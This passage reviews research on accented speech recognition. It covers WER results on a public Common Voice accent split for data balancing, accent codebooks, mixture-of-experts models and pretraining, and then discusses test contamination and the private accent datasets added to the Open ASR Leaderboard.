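For comparisons with larger training sets, researchers can use a public split of Common Voice. Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues (2023) created it in *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* because earlier studies had split the recordings in ways that others could not reproduce. The training set contains five accents (US, English, Australian, Canadian and Scottish), and the test set adds nine more, from Africa, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and Wales. No speaker appears in both sets.

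The two training sets are about 100 and 620 hours long. The table compares several changes to the training data, the input and the model. The last column is the difference between the averages for unseen and seen accents.

| Training | WER, seen accents | WER, unseen accents | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, ordinary recogniser | 14.05% | 23.67% | 9.6 |
| 100 hours, balanced accents | 14.73% | 23.86% | 9.1 |
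| 100 hours, voice summary added to input | 14.15% | 23.58% | 9.4 |
| 100 hours, domain adversarial training | 14.00% | 23.38% | 9.4 |
| 100 hours, accent codebooks | 13.57% | 22.86% | 9.3 |
| 620 hours, ordinary recogniser | 6.04% | 13.46% | 7.4 |
| 620 hours, voice summary added to input | 6.40% | 13.69% | 7.3 |

Resampling the training data to balance accents showed no sign of helping unseen accents. The ordinary 100-hour set has 64 hours of US speech and less than 3 of Scottish, and the balanced set evens out the five accents. With the balanced set, WER rose for both seen and unseen accents, though the increase for unseen accents is small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups narrowed by half a point only because WER rose more for seen accents. That rise is unsurprising, since US speech makes up more than half of the test for seen accents and balancing reduced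 its share of the training data.

The voice summary is an added input, a list of numbers describing the speaker's voice and the recording conditions over each second of sound. It made almost no difference with 100 hours and slightly raised WER for both groups with 620 hours.

Training on more recordings of the same five accents had a much larger effect. Going from 100 to 620 hours lowered WER by 8.0 points for those accents and by 10.2 points for the nine unseen ones. The relative reduction was larger for seen accents (57% against 43%), so the ratio of unseen to seen WER rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

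Pretraining on speech from an unrelated collection also helped. In a later paper, *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks*, Prabhu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pretrained HuBERT on the 620 hours without transcripts and then fine-tuned it on the 100 transcribed hours. WER was 9.1% for seen accents and 17.1% for unseen ones. When they started instead from a HuBERT model already pretrained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, the rates fell to 6.3% and 13.1%.

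The 2023 paper changes the model's design so that the recogniser learns a separate set of 50 vectors, called a codebook, for each training accent. During recognition it tries all five codebooks and keeps the most probable transcript. When Prabhu and colleagues forced it to use only one, New Zealand speakers had a WER of 18.7% with the Australian codebook and 25.7% with the Canadian one. Welsh speakers did best with the codebook for England, and Indian speakers with the one for the US. An average over "unseen accents" therefore depends heavily on how many of them closely resemble an accent in the training data.

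The test sets are also small, with about 10 minutes of Scottish speech, 16 of Welsh and 23 of Malaysian, so results for single accents are uncertain. A gain on this split also may not carry over to another dataset. Domain adversarial training, which discourages the encoder from representing accent, lowered WER for the unseen Common Voice accents by 0.3 points but raised it from 33.3% to 33.5% on L2-ARCTIC. The codebooks lowered WER in both cases.

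As of December 2026, no one appears to have tested accent-based masking, voice conversion or the selection of new recordings on this split. In a separate experiment by Klumpp and colleagues, synthetic accents did little to improve recognition for speakers of other accents. Halychanskyi and colleagues did not test such speakers.

### When a model learns specialised parts for each accent

The most informative recent results on the split come from another change in model design. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, added groups of five small networks, called experts, at three points in a recogniser's encoder. At each point, a router selects two of the five for each recording. The first stage of training uses accent labels to steer each recording towards the expert for its accent. The second stage drops the labels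 and trains the router to select the experts that give the best transcript.

The table compares their system with the best earlier published one and with an ordinary recogniser of the same size that they trained themselves.

| Training set | System | WER, seen accents | WER, unseen accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Earlier published system | 13.6% | 22.9% |
| 100 hours | Ordinary recogniser | 13.8% | 23.7% |
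| 100 hours | With experts | 12.7% | 22.3% |
| 620 hours | Earlier published system | 3.80% | 9.19% |
| 620 hours | Ordinary recogniser | 3.53% | 9.52% |
| 620 hours | With experts | 3.10% | 8.65% |

Compared with the ordinary recogniser, the method reduced WER by a relative 8.0% for seen accents and 5.9% for unseen ones with the smaller training set, and by 12.2% and 9.1% with the larger. The gap between seen and unseen accents was wider when the method was compared with the earlier systems, where the reductions were 6.6% and 2.6% with the smaller set, and 18.4% and 5.9% with the larger. That comparison is less fair because the earlier systems differed in other ways too.

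With 620 hours of training, the experts lowered WER more for unseen accents (0.87 percentage points) than for seen ones (0.43). The gap between the two groups' WERs narrowed from 6.0 points to 5.6, but the ratio of unseen to seen WER rose from 2.7 to 2.8.

The pattern changed when Lee and colleagues pretrained the recogniser on LibriSpeech before fine-tuning it on the 100-hour set. With their largest model, the experts lowered average WER from 6.9% to 5.5% for seen accents and from 17.3% to 12.5% for unseen ones, relative gains of about 20% and 28%. Some of the biggest improvements were for the Hong Kong and Malaysian accents, which each have about half an hour of test speech or less. Without those two accents, the unseen gain would still be about 24%. The version with experts also had 14% more parameters, which may account for some of the benefit.

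Using accent labels throughout training was worse for unseen accents. The second stage, without labels, lowered WER by 5% for seen accents and 12% for unseen ones, but it also included 20 extra passes through the data. Supplying the correct label during recognition lowered the average WER for seen accents to 5.2–5.3%, but an unseen accent has no correct label. Input-level methods that attach accent labels to the speech have the same problem, and their developers should test whether improving results for known accents makes the recogniser less able to handle new ones.

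### Private recordings as a check

Once a test is public, developers can train on it by accident or tune their systems to it. Akeret measured how much this can distort results by training Whisper on a public Swiss German test set and no other Swiss German speech. WER on that test was 13.9%, lower than the 17.5% of an earlier model whose documentation listed the test among its training data. Akeret's own model, trained on 1,367 hours of separate recordings, had a WER of 25.6%. The task was to turn dialect into written Standard German, so a model trained on the test could do well partly by learning the wording of its reference translations.

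Beck and colleagues limited this risk by recording new conversations for their call-centre test, but the recordings are now public and later models may learn from them. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, keeps some of its recordings private. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of more than 60 recognisers. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the leaderboard added 11 private English datasets from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, with about 30 hours of American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian speech. Developers submit a model, and the leaderboard's staff run it on the private recordings.

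The leaderboard shows one average for the American datasets and another for the rest. It omits the scores for individual datasets so that developers can't tune a model to one accent or supplier. As a result, readers can't see which group a model serves worst, because a good result on Canadian speech can offset a poor one on Indian speech.

The two averages also mix accent with speaking style. Three of the five American datasets are conversations, compared with two of the six others, and every dataset counts equally within its average. Suppose a recogniser had a WER of 4% on all read speech and 12% on all conversation, whatever the accent. Its American average would be 8.8% and its non-American average 6.7%, so it would appear more accurate for non-American speakers. The same effect could hide a real disadvantage for them. Comparing accents separately for read speech and conversation would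 avoid the problem.

Keeping test recordings private doesn't guarantee that their accents are absent from a model's training data. Any large recogniser has probably learned from some Indian and Australian speech, and both suppliers of the recordings also sell training data. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these recordings, but acknowledges that a model trained on similar ones could have an advantage. Using two suppliers reduces that advantage, and the leaderboard's main ranking excludes the private sets unless a user chooses to include them.

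Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, describe how Indian English and Hindi speech from 4,888 speakers was later added to the leaderboard. Each language has a public part and a private part that share no speakers. If the two parts are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public part has probably learned something specific to that test.
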